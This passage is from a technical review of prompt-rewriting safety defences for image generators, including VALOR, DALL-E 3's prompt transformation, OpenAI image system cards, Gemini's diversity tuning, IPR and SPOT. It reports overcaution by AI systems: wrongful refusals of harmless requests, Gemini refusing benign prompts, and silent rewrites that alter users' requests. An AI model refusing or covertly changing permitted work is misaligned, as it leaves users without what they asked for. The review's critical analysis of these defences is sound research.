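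The drawback is that the language model is given no information about which wordings produce unsafe images. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give two examples in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*: "zombie" and the name of the burlesque performer Dita Von Teese. Both look harmless in text but often lead to violent or sexual pictures, so a model given only the prompt may leave them in. Their system, VALOR, therefore adds checks before and after the rewrite. They published the paper in November 2025 for AAAI 2026, an artificial intelligence conference.

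### How VALOR selects prompts and instructions

VALOR first runs three checks on the prompt. The word check looks for exact matches with a list of more than 150 blocked terms. The semantic check uses a sentence encoder $f$, which turns text into a vector, and compares the prompt $p$ with a set $U$ of unsafe phrases. It flags the prompt if

$$\max_{r\in U}\cos\big(f(p),f(r)\big)>0.32,$$

where the cosine is higher the closer two vectors are in direction. This can catch a paraphrase that contains no blocked word.

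The value check looks for combinations that are offensive only together, such as pole dancing at a funeral. It compares the prompt with a set $L$ of sensitive places and a set $A$ of inappropriate acts, and flags it only if both similarities exceed a threshold:

$$\max_{\ell\in L}\cos\big(f(p),f(\ell)\big)>\tau_v \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{a\in A}\cos\big(f(p),f(a)\big)>\tau_v$$

The lists are very broad. The places include schools, national parks and the Eiffel Tower, and the acts include "party", "drinking" and "selling products". A prompt for a birthday party at a school contains a term from each list.

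If none of these checks flags the prompt, VALOR sends it to the generator unchanged. Otherwise VALOR checks whether the prompt prohibits something, as in "naked running is forbidden", because a generator may draw naked runners despite the word "forbidden". Zhao and colleagues describe this check in one place as a rule applied to the sentence's grammar and in another as a classification by a language model.

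The results determine which of three instructions the rewriting model receives:

- For a prohibition, the instruction asks for a sign with a crossed-out symbol.
- If the value check flagged the prompt, the instruction asks for a setting or behaviour that respects local norms and keeps the creative idea.
- In all other cases, the instruction tells the model to remove sexual, violent, hateful and illegal content. It bans words such as "blood" and "zombie" and recommends neutral language or fantasy metaphors.

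Turning a prohibition into a sign avoids the generator's poor handling of negation, but it depends on text drawn inside the image, where rewriting also has limits.

The rewrite replaces the original prompt only if it passes another safety check. Zhao and colleagues don't say what happens if it fails. The generator then makes an image, and an image classifier checks it. If the classifier flags the image, VALOR adds a fixed suffix to the rewritten prompt, for example "in artistic illustration style, with safe and respectful composition", and generates a second image. The published procedure records the classifier's verdict on the second image but returns the image either way.

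### A harmless request in the pipeline

Suppose a catering company asks for "a photo of a chef holding a knife in a school kitchen". The word check flags the prompt because "knife" is on the blocked list, under self-harm and illegal activity. Assume the value check doesn't flag it, because the school is on the list of sensitive places but holding a knife is not on the list of inappropriate acts. The prompt also contains no prohibition, so the language model receives the general instruction to remove harmful content.

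A plausible rewrite is "a photo of a cheerful chef preparing vegetables in a school kitchen". The picture would probably pass the image check, and the company would get something close to what it wanted, perhaps without the knife. If the classifier wrongly flagged it, for example because of a red sauce, VALOR would add the suffix and return an illustration, which would be safe but useless to a company that had asked for a photo.

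### VALOR's results

Zhao and colleagues combined VALOR with four small open language models and four generators. They judged the images with Stable Diffusion's output filter. The table shows the share of images from I2P's sexual prompts that the filter flagged with two of the language models, Zephyr (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion).

| Generator | No defence | VALOR with Zephyr | VALOR with Llama 3.2 |
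|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 32.1% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| SDXL | 21.3% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 27.8% | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| PixArt-α | 6.3% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

VALOR reduced the rate on every generator without retraining, including on newer models with different text encoders. This is the clearest evidence so far in this literature that plain-text rewriting carries over between generators. However, the researchers don't name the classifier that triggers VALOR's second attempt. If it is the same output filter used to judge the results, VALOR gets another try at exactly the images that would have counted as failures.

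In the main comparison, on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 7.3% of images from the sexual prompts were still flagged with VALOR. RECE, a method that erases concepts from the model's weights, did slightly better at 7.1%, although Zhao and colleagues call VALOR's result the best. VALOR removed 94.8% of the harmful content found by another classifier, NudeNet, and 98.5% of that found by a third, Q16, while the next best method, ESD, removed 88.6% and 75.0%. On 500 prompts from the web forum 4chan, VALOR reduced the flagged share from 16.8% to 0.4%.

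The abstract's claim of reductions of "up to 100.00%" comes from more detailed tests on the seven I2P categories and four sets of adversarial prompts. VALOR's eleven figures in these tests range from 98.0% to 100% safe, and all of them match whole numbers out of 150. Most of the unprotected model's figures do not, so the two sets of figures may come from different samples. Even if VALOR produced no flagged images in 150 attempts, its true failure rate could be as high as about 2%.

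The results for text alignment are hard to interpret. On the sexual prompts, VALOR raised the CLIP score on Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 26.70 to 27.69, although removing nudity would normally lower it. The researchers don't say which text they compared the images with, but it was probably the rewritten prompts, which would explain the increase. If so, the score shows that the generator followed the rewrite but doesn't measure whether the rewrite kept what the user wanted.

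On harmless COCO captions, the CLIP score was 24.65 with and without VALOR. This is better evidence that VALOR doesn't harm most ordinary requests, as one would expect if its checks let them pass unchanged. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many captions VALOR rewrote, but some everyday ones may well have triggered it, because the blocked list includes "baby", "teen" and "knife".

VALOR also adds little time. Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 1.8 seconds to generate an image without VALOR, 2.6 seconds when VALOR used a DeepSeek language model, and 4.3 seconds when it used Zephyr.

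### False alarms and missed prompts

The researchers built two test sets for the harder cases. Intent-452 contains warnings, prohibitions and educational requests that mention sensitive subjects. Value-412 contains prompts describing activities in places such as mosques, memorials and schools, and 63% of them violate a social norm.

Detection accuracy was between 92.0% and 100% on Intent-452 and between 86.2% and 98.7% on Value-412. With the smallest of the four language models, a version of Qwen with 1.8 billion parameters, VALOR missed up to a third of the prompts it should have caught on Intent-452, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model's weaker understanding. With the other three models, error rates were mostly below 10%.

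To see what each check contributes, the researchers removed the checks one at a time and tested VALOR on Value-412, with the DeepSeek model and Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Version | Acceptable prompts flagged | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Full VALOR | 6.5% | 11.2% |
| Without the word check | 7.2% | 13.5% |
| Without the semantic check | 4.6% | 16.6% |
| Without the value check | 8.5% | 12.7% |
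| Rewriting every prompt | 100% | 0% |

The semantic check made the largest difference. Without the value check, VALOR missed only about four more of the roughly 259 violations, even though the researchers designed that check for this task.

The false alarms also don't fit the published rule, which is that VALOR flags a prompt if any of its checks does. Removing a check should therefore never increase false alarms, yet they rose when either the word check or the value check was removed. The differences are one to three prompts, so they may be random variation, or the test may have included a step that the rule leaves out.

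The image scores for Value-412 are weak evidence of whether the images respect social norms. Stable Diffusion's filter classed at least 84.9% of the generators' images as safe, even though most prompts described a violation. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for their test sets. A simpler explanation is that the filter checks for a short list of mainly sexual concepts and cannot detect violations such as disrespect at a memorial. Human raters would have to judge whether VALOR makes such images more acceptable.

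### What the final suffix contributes

VALOR's results combine the effects of the rewrite and the final suffix. If the rewrite leaves a share $u$ of images unsafe, and a share $v$ of those remain unsafe after the second attempt, the final unsafe rate is $u \times v$. Zhao and colleagues report only this final rate, and none of their ablations removes the second attempt.

For the sexual I2P prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, VALOR produces 92.7% safe images in one comparison and 100% in another, while the figures for the unprotected model and four other defences are identical in both. The lower figure may come from before the second attempt and the higher one from after it. If so, the rewrite reduced the unsafe share from 32.1% to 7.3%, and the second attempt removed the rest. The researchers don't explain the difference, which could also come from different samples or a mistake.

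The suffix wouldn't account for all of any measured gain from the second attempt, because a new attempt may produce a safe image by chance. If a rewritten prompt produces unsafe images 20% of the time, trying once more after each failure lowers the rate to 4% even without the suffix. A fair test would compare second attempts with and without the suffix.

The suffix may also affect the judge. It specifies an illustration, and some images might pass the second check only because of their style. *UnsafeBench* found this weakness in classifiers.

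### Prompt transformation in DALL-E 3

OpenAI put an instructed rewriter into a widely used product two years before VALOR. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) calls the technique prompt transformation. ChatGPT rewrote each request before DALL-E 3 received it, to add detail and to make the text comply with OpenAI's rules. It removed the names of public figures, described branded objects in generic terms and gave people specific attributes if the user hadn't.

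The early version of DALL-E 3 could still show a recognisable public figure after rewriting had removed the name from the prompt. In one of OpenAI's examples, "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" became "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii". OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and an image classifier. In a test of 500 prompts that GPT-4 wrote to request public figures, the share of images showing one fell from 2.5% to zero.

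A harder test used 500 early-user prompts that had tended to produce images of public figures. With all safeguards in place, 0.7% still produced them. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of the prompts, and the image system, including its output classifier, blocked another 29.0%. Users would have received an acceptable picture for only 36.5%, even though the service included a rewriter. These figures cover all the safeguards together, so they don't show what rewriting alone achieved.

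OpenAI did score the rewriting on its own for how well the prompts met its guidelines for describing people in varied ways. Tuning ChatGPT's instruction raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewrite raised it to 75.3 with GPT-4 and to 77.1 with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned for the task. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, but they suggest that a strong general model can come close to a weaker one fine-tuned for the task. OpenAI used only the tuned instruction at launch, because a second rewrite would have made the service slower and more complex.

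Like VALOR, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 made a second attempt when its output classifier flagged a sexually suggestive image that the user hadn't asked for. It generated the image again from the same prompt while the classifier steered denoising away from suggestive content. This avoids imposing a new style on the picture, but it requires access to the generator's internals.

### What OpenAI discloses about later image models

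OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) mostly describes blocking. Classifiers block some requests before generation, and a separate reasoning model checks the inputs and the finished image. In the system's "thinking" mode, a language model works through the request before making an image. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
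|---|---|---|
| Images generated from adversarial prompts | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images before blocking | 22.0% | 6.7% |
| Share of violating images caught by blocking | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violating images left after blocking | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode produced far fewer violating images, but blocking caught a smaller share of them, so the two modes ended up almost equally safe. One likely reason is that thinking mode transformed the obvious cases, which blocking would have caught anyway, and left the harder ones. Its main benefit in this test was that users received a permitted picture more often.

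This comparison is the closest OpenAI's figures come to measuring the effect of transforming requests, but it doesn't isolate that effect. Thinking mode also adds web search and other tools, and OpenAI doesn't show how the text changes before it reaches the generator. The model was also trained to transform requests, so the result is little evidence of how well a general model would do by only following an instruction.

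OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes refusals and blocking but no rewriting. On adversarial prompts, the larger of its two models, Sunburst, produced a safe image in 77.0% of cases, and the safeguards blocked another 21.9%. In the remaining 1.09%, a user would have seen an unsafe image. The rate for Images 2.0 was 1.64% in the same test, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

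How often OpenAI's system returned a safe image depended heavily on the subject. It did so in 90.4% of attempts with political prompts, but in only 10.4% with sexual prompts, where the safeguards blocked 89.1% of attempts. VALOR would instead try to produce a harmless image in such cases.

| Model | Rewriting | Blocking of prompts | Blocking of images | Separate measurement of rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
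| DALL-E 3 (2023) | Described, with examples | Refusals, classifiers and blocklists | Classifiers | Only for how prompts describe people |
| Images 2.0 (April 2026) | Described briefly, for thinking mode | Classifiers and a reasoning model | Reasoning model | None; OpenAI compares whole modes |
| Images 2.5 (September 2026) | Not described | Language-model checks and a reasoning model | Reasoning model | None |

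OpenAI has since released Images 2.6 (ETV Bharat, *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images*, 2026). OpenAI's index page, *Deployment safety*, lists a separate system card for that model.

### How a general rule can distort ordinary requests

A rewriting rule that helps with most requests can spoil those it doesn't fit, as OpenAI found with DALL-E 3's descriptions of people. When one request asked for tiny potato kings in a palace built of potatoes, the rewritten prompt added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens. In another example, adding the word "Japanese" to the description of an elderly man in a park changed the background as well as the man. OpenAI acknowledged that such rewrites may alter a prompt's meaning and may not match what users want.

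Google had a much more public failure in February 2024. About three weeks after its Gemini app began offering pictures of people, users started complaining that it depicted the race of historical figures inaccurately, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. Google stopped generating images of people while it worked on a fix.

Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may not want only one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those for a specific type of person or a historical setting. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

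Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote only of "tuning" and didn't say whether Google had rewritten prompts, trained the model differently or done both. His account contains no measurements of unsafe images, so it isn't evidence for or against rewriting as a safety measure. It does show that a reasonable default can produce false pictures if nothing checks whether it suits the request. A safety rewriter with a general rule against weapons or uniforms could make a picture of a historical battle inaccurate in the same way.

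### Silent changes, disclosure and refusal

Even a low rate of false alarms can affect many people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, 100 of which break its rules, and VALOR makes errors at the same rates as on Value-412. VALOR would rewrite 89 of the harmful requests and 644 of the harmless ones, so about seven in eight rewrites would be unnecessary. The false-alarm rate could be lower in practice, since Value-412 contains many borderline cases, but a service would need to measure it on its own traffic.

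Refusing those 644 requests would leave the users without an image. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator that followed DALL-E 3, reports the effect of adding refusals by the chat model to the existing blocks. On conversations adapted from attempts to break the safeguards, unsafe results fell from 4.5% to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay by OpenAI's head of model behaviour about the same launch, describes a move away from blanket refusals towards preventing real-world harm.

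Users who get a refusal at least know that something happened and can rephrase the request or complain, whereas a silent rewrite gives them a picture that seems to follow their own prompt. A catering company that asks for a chef with a knife and gets one without may blame a poor generator and try the same request again. The problem is more serious when the picture is supposed to be accurate, because a user who doesn't know about the rewrite may take the changed detail for a fact.

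OpenAI told users on its DALL-E 3 page that ChatGPT would automatically write detailed prompts to bring their ideas to life, but didn't explain there that the rewriting also enforces rules. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* criticised this as "a stealth moderation system". The description is partly fair. OpenAI had explained the practice in its system card, but few users are likely to read that technical document.

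Microsoft's *What is prompt transformation?* explains that its DALL-E 3 service applied a "safety and quality system message" to each prompt and then ran a content filter before generation. The service returned the altered text to developers in a field called revised_prompt, so they could compare it with the original, but their users saw it only if the app displayed it. In a 2026 version of the page, Microsoft states that existing deployments no longer work and directs developers to OpenAI's newer image models. It also says that prompt transformation isn't available for models that don't return revised_prompt.

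VALOR keeps a similar record of each request, with the original prompt, the rewrite, the final image and the result of the safety check. Zhao and colleagues name honesty as one of their three principles, but they define it as keeping the image faithful to the user's intent, and they don't describe showing the user the record.

A service could easily disclose the rewrite because it is ordinary text, unlike the learned vectors of PromptGuard or PromptSafe, which no user could read. It could show the new wording beside the picture or ask the user to approve the wording before generating the picture. The catering company would then notice the missing knife and could explain what the picture was for. But someone trying to evade the rules would also learn which words trigger a rewrite, so a service might reveal less when it suspects deliberate misuse.

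## Rewriting checked against the generated image (Iterative Prompt Refinement and SPOT)

A rewriter that receives only text can misjudge a prompt, because harmless wording can produce an unsafe image, as happened with many I2P prompts, and alarming wording can produce a harmless one. Q16 and NudeNet flagged only 51% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the test prompts in CoProV2, a collection that a language model wrote around 723 harmful concepts. The classifiers will have missed some unsafe images, but often the generator had left out the unsafe part of the prompt.

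A text-only rewriter therefore tends to pass innocent-looking prompts that lead to unsafe images, and to rewrite alarming prompts whose images are safe. VALOR checks the generated image, but if the image fails, VALOR only adds a fixed suffix to the prompt. Two later methods make more use of the image. In Iterative Prompt Refinement (IPR), a vision-language model checks each image and decides whether to change the prompt. SPOT first searches for a safer prompt, then uses a vision-language model to accept or reject the result.

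### How IPR keeps or changes a prompt

Jeon and colleagues published Iterative Prompt Refinement (IPR) in September 2025. To build its training data, they generated images from 3,390 I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and gave each prompt and image to GPT-4.1, which returned either "keep" or a safer prompt. In one example from GPT-4.1's instructions, a cat with a gun becomes a cat with a toy water gun. In another, the prompt is "a cute puppy" but the image shows violence, so the new prompt has the puppy playing in a park.

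The instruction is contradictory when an alarming prompt produces a safe image. GPT-4.1 must answer "keep" only if both the prompt and the image are completely safe, but must change the prompt only if the image is unsafe. IPR may therefore have learned from the training data to make some of the unnecessary changes it was meant to avoid.

The researchers used this data to fine-tune the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. In use, the generator first makes an image from the user's prompt. The refiner receives that prompt and the image. If it answers "keep", the user gets the image. Otherwise, the generator makes a new image from the revised prompt and the next round begins. The loop stops after a set number of rounds, at most three in the tests.

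If the loop runs to its limit, the refiner does not check the last image. With a limit of one round, it checks the image from the original prompt and writes a new prompt, and the user receives the unchecked image generated from that new prompt.

The refiner also has no memory of its earlier attempts. In round $t$ it chooses its answer from

$$\pi\big(p^{(t)}\mid p^{(0)},\,i^{(t-1)}\big),$$

where $p^{(0)}$ is the user's prompt and $i^{(t-1)}$ is the latest image. If a revised prompt fails, the refiner doesn't know which wording it used and may try it again. *Test-time Prompt Refinement for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), which uses a similar loop to make images follow prompts more accurately, gives its model the history of revisions as well as the latest image. Jeon and colleagues accept that leaving out the history can lead to worse decisions in complex cases, but it makes training much simpler.

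### The reward for stopping

After imitation, Jeon and colleagues trained the refiner by reinforcement learning on 842 prompts. The reward $R$ for an image adds its safety according to Q16 to its weighted CLIP similarity to the original prompt. Only the final image matters to the user, but its reward equals the first image's reward plus the improvement made in each round. If the rewards are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the final 0.8 is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1. The researchers could therefore train the refiner one round at a time to maximise

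$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(p_0,i')-R(p_0,i)+\alpha\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{keep}]\big],$$

where $p_0$ is the original prompt, $i$ is the current image, $i'$ is the next one, and $\alpha$ is a bonus for answering "keep". The refiner does best to keep an image whenever it expects a rewrite to improve the reward by less than $\alpha$, which the researchers set to 0.3.

Suppose that a rewrite leaves alignment unchanged. If it would lower Q16's confidence that an image is inappropriate from 0.6 to 0.2, the gain of 0.4 exceeds the bonus, so the refiner should rewrite. If the confidence starts at 0.25, even a perfect rewrite gains less than the bonus, so the refiner should keep the image. It should also keep an image at 0.55 if the expected confidence after a rewrite is 0.3, even though Q16 rates the original image as more likely inappropriate than not.

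Training the refiner one round at a time is equivalent to training the whole loop only if the training images cover those it will receive in use. Jeon and colleagues used the images from their dataset, which were generated from the original prompts. The refiner was therefore not trained on images generated from its own rewrites, which it receives from the second round on.

A larger bonus should mean less rewriting and more unsafe images. After three rounds, the inappropriate probability was 0.16 with a bonus of 0.1, 0.13 with 0.3 and 0.29 with 0.5, so the smallest bonus did not give the lowest probability. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the difference between 0.16 and 0.13 may be due to chance.

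### IPR's results

Jeon and colleagues used the same 300 I2P prompts and template prompts as Wu and colleagues did for POSI. The rates below are probabilities of generating an inappropriate image.

| Generator and prompts | Classifier | No defence | POSI | IPR, 1 round | IPR, 2 rounds | IPR, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, I2P | Q16 and NudeNet | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
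| Stable Diffusion 1.4, I2P | Multi-Headed | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, template | Q16 and NudeNet | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, I2P | Q16 and NudeNet | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, template | Q16 and NudeNet | 0.86 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the I2P rate fell from 0.43 to 0.17 after one round and 0.14 after two. The published figure for three rounds is 0.29, but this must be a misprint because the six category rates average 0.13.

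Q16 supplied IPR's safety reward during training, and POSI also trained on Q16, so the Multi-Headed classifier gives a fairer comparison between them. By that measure, one round of IPR was no better than POSI on I2P, and three rounds were only slightly better. One round was clearly worse than POSI on sexual prompts (0.27 against 0.19) but better on violent ones (0.13 against 0.20), though the classifier recognises violence poorly.

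These results don't show how much the refiner gains from seeing images. After imitation alone, one round of IPR scored 0.35 as measured by Q16 and NudeNet, compared with 0.38 for POSI at the same stage. But IPR also used a different base model and learned from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jeon and colleagues don't report a direct test, which would train the same refiner on the same prompts without the images.

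IPR also worked with other defences. Adding one round of IPR to a negative prompt lowered the I2P rate on version 1.4 from 0.27 to 0.10, compared with 0.13 when Wu and colleagues added POSI. With ESD, where POSI had brought no overall gain, one round of IPR lowered the rate from 0.24 to 0.18. With the maximum setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, the rate was 0.11 whether one round of IPR or POSI was added.

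The tests of a larger refiner, with 7 billion parameters, are more informative about the decision to stop.

| Refiner | Rounds | Inappropriate probability | BLIP score | Requests that ended with "keep" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1 | 0.18 | 0.233 | 7.9% |
| 3 billion | 2 | 0.15 | 0.219 | 12.2% |
| 3 billion | 3 | 0.13 | 0.212 | 14.8% |
| 7 billion | 1 | 0.19 | 0.245 | 36.8% |
| 7 billion | 2 | 0.17 | 0.240 | 78.4% |
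| 7 billion | 3 | 0.16 | 0.239 | 89.0% |

The smaller refiner left only 7.9% of prompts unchanged, although about 51% of Stable Diffusion's original images for these prompts were not flagged. It must therefore have replaced an unflagged image in at least 43 of every 100 requests. Each extra round made the images safer but took them further from what the user had asked for. After two or three rounds, IPR with the smaller refiner had a BLIP score below POSI's 0.230, so it followed the original prompt less closely than POSI did.

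The larger refiner kept more of the user's intent but was slightly less safe. It also generated fewer images because it stopped earlier. With a limit of three rounds, the smaller refiner needs an average of about 3.7 images per request and the larger one about 2.0, calculated from the shares in the table. Jeon and colleagues name the extra computation as the method's main limitation.

Jeon and colleagues did not report results for IPR on harmless captions. SPOT's developers later ran it on captions from COCO and found that it left only 54.9% of them unchanged, even though it checks the generated image. POSI left 25.9% unchanged, VALOR 92.4% and SPOT 97.7%. For DALL-E 3 and SDXL, Jeon and colleagues show example images but no rates.

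### How far a safe generator must move from the original

SPOT, short for Selective Prompt Projection, appeared in February 2026. Its developers start from a mathematical limit on how much safer a generator can become while still producing nearly the same images. They measure the change with total variation distance. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

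The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcome in common. It is also the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose the prompt "a boxer after a fight" can produce only three kinds of picture, each with an unsafety score from 0 to 1.

| Picture | Unsafety score | Original generator | With a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
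| Clean face | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Bruised face | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Bloody face | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The total variation distance is half of 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15, which is 0.15. The average unsafety falls from 0.2 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.20 = 0.26 to 0.2 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.05 = 0.12. This improvement of 0.14 is slightly less than the total variation distance.

SPOT's developers prove that the improvement can never be greater than the distance. Let $G^*$ be the original generator, $G$ the defended one, and $u(G\mid c)$ the average unsafety of the images that $G$ makes from prompt $c$. Then

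$$u(G\mid c)\ \ge\ u(G^*\mid c)-\mathrm{TV}\big(G(\cdot\mid c),\,G^*(\cdot\mid c)\big).$$

The same holds for averages over many prompts. The theorem holds however the defence works, provided that the original generator stays fixed as the point of comparison, the same score from 0 to 1 measures both generators, and any average uses the same prompts for both. For example, a service whose images have an average unsafety of 0.50 can't reduce it to 0.05 without moving at least 45% of the probability to different images.

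The developers call this the Safety-Prompt Alignment Tradeoff, but the name suggests more than they prove. Their theorem shows that the images must change, but not that they must become worse or follow the prompt less well. In the boxing example, the only change is that bloody faces are replaced. The theorem requires no change for a prompt that never produces an unsafe image.

The developers also compared defences on three generators and found that those with lower unsafe rates tended to change the images from harmless COCO captions more. They present this as support for the trade-off, but the theorem doesn't predict the pattern, which reflects how crudely many existing defences work. SPOT had the lowest unsafe rates in their main comparison, yet its COCO scores barely changed.

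### The nearest safe prompt

The theorem suggests changing only the prompts that need it, and those as little as possible. SPOT's developers define a set of safe prompts, with a tolerance $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{safe},\tau}=\{c:\ u(G^*\mid c)\le\tau\}$$

The ideal defence leaves every prompt in this set unchanged and replaces any other prompt with the nearest member of the set, a step called projection. Distance is the angle between two prompts' embeddings. Every prompt that reaches the generator then has an average unsafety of at most $\tau$, so the whole system does too. The proof that a nearest safe prompt exists also requires that small changes in a prompt never cause abrupt changes in the generator's output.

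No one can calculate the ideal projection, because it would require the average unsafety of every possible prompt. SPOT approximates it in two stages.

In the first stage, which uses only text, a language model proposes rewrites, by default 16 per step for up to three steps. SPOT scores each candidate by its distance in meaning and adds a heavy penalty if its estimated risk exceeds $\tau$. It keeps whichever scores best among the candidates and the current prompt, and can stop early once the estimated risk is low enough.

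To estimate risk, SPOT asks the language model whether the prompt is safe (A) or unsafe (B) and reads the probabilities of the two answers:

$$\hat u=\frac{p_B}{p_A+p_B}$$

If A has a probability of 0.76 and B has a probability of 0.04, the score is 0.05, which just meets the default tolerance. If neither letter is among the 20 most likely answers, SPOT assigns a score of 0.5, far above the tolerance.

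In the second stage, the generator makes an image from the chosen prompt, and a vision-language model answers the same A-or-B question about the image. SPOT accepts the image only if the score is at most $\tau$. Otherwise it tries again, up to a fixed limit. The developers found that the prompts changed little after two retries. If the unsafe content is the whole point of a request, SPOT may return a safer substitute.

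SafeQwen2.5-VL-7B, a model from the South Korean research institute ETRI, judges the images. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), the model adds a small classifier for 20 categories of harmful images to an ordinary vision-language model. SPOT uses the probabilities of the letters A and B instead of those categories. DiSCO uses contrastive image scoring.

SPOT's instructions are much stricter than most services would want. The judge must treat an image as unsafe unless it would suit a children's picture book. The rewriting model must produce a "bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene", and this takes priority over the original atmosphere. A request for a haunted house, a funeral or a war memorial in the rain would lose its mood even if nobody considered it harmful.

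### SPOT's results and cost

The developers tested SPOT on 8,000 CoProV2 prompts, all of I2P and 932 harmful prompts from *Unsafe Diffusion*. They measured inappropriate probability with Q16 and NudeNet, and image quality and text alignment on 3,000 COCO captions.

| Generator | Defence | CoProV2 | I2P | Unsafe Diffusion | COCO, FID (lower is better) | COCO, CLIP (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
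| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | None | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 32.34 | 33.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | POSI | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 34.26 | 28.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | VALOR | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 32.61 | 33.28 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PromptGuard | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 46.39 | 27.70 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SPOT | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 32.46 | 33.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | None | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 32.78 | 34.95 |
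| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SPOT | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 32.85 | 34.92 |
| SDXL | None | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 32.36 | 36.05 |
| SDXL | SPOT | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 32.45 | 36.01 |

SPOT had the lowest unsafe rate in every test, with almost no measured downside for harmless requests. GuardT2I, which screens prompts, came fairly close on safety, with an unsafe rate of 0.09 on I2P for Stable Diffusion 1.5, but it refused 32.9% of the COCO captions. The evidence for SPOT also has an advantage over that for POSI and IPR, because SPOT does not use Q16 or NudeNet as part of its defence.

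The cheerful style probably contributes to the very low rates. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that Q16 and NudeNet together wrongly flagged about 9% of safe images, which is higher than SPOT's total rate in every test. Bright, relaxed scenes may trigger fewer false alarms than ordinary safe pictures. If so, the measured rates reflect a change of mood as well as the removal of harmful content. CLIP scores on COCO don't measure how this change affects a user with a dark but permissible idea, because SPOT left nearly all the COCO captions unchanged.

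The results for competing defences also call for some caution, because PromptGuard's CLIP score on COCO fell by 5.7 points in SPOT's evaluation but by 0.6 when Yuan and colleagues measured it on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SPOT's developers ran no repeated trials because of the expense, so they report no error margins. They also left IPR out of the safety comparison, so there is no direct test of which loop produces fewer unsafe images.

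On a machine with eight H100 processors, SPOT took an average of 0.38 seconds per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 0.40 with version 2.1 and 0.58 with SDXL, including image generation. A version that also used the vision-language model during the search took between 1.82 and 2.51 seconds, so screening candidates as text made SPOT four to five times faster. Times and costs would be quite different for an operator who has less powerful hardware or pays a closed service for every image.

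### Where SPOT departs from its theorem

SPOT chooses the best of a few dozen candidates, which may not include the nearest safe prompt. Raising the number of candidates per step from 4 to 64 didn't help, and the inappropriate probability rose slightly, from 0.03 to 0.04. The quality of the candidates mattered more. When the smallest Qwen language model generated them, 14% of images from I2P were inappropriate, compared with about 4% for much larger ones. The instruction to make every scene cheerful also works against finding the nearest safe prompt, because the nearest safe prompt to a gloomy request would usually still be gloomy.

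Applying a true projection a second time changes nothing, because the first output is already in the safe set. When the developers ran SPOT on its own rewrites of CoProV2 prompts, 77.9% stayed the same, and in the next run 90.6% did. SPOT's rewrites stabilise over repeated passes, but often not after the first.

The theorem concerns a prompt's average over all the images it could produce, while SPOT checks only one image. Even with a perfect judge, a prompt that produces unsafe images 30% of the time would pass this check 70% of the time. This matters little if the user receives only the checked image, but it would matter if a service then used the accepted prompt to make three more.

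The score that SPOT compares with $\tau$ is also only a model's output for a particular question. A score of 0.05 doesn't mean that an accepted image has a 5% chance of being unsafe, unless the scores have been shown to match real frequencies. The developers acknowledge most of these gaps. They don't claim to find the best prompt, and they describe acceptance as a check on one image that doesn't guarantee anything about others.

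### What each loop gains from the image

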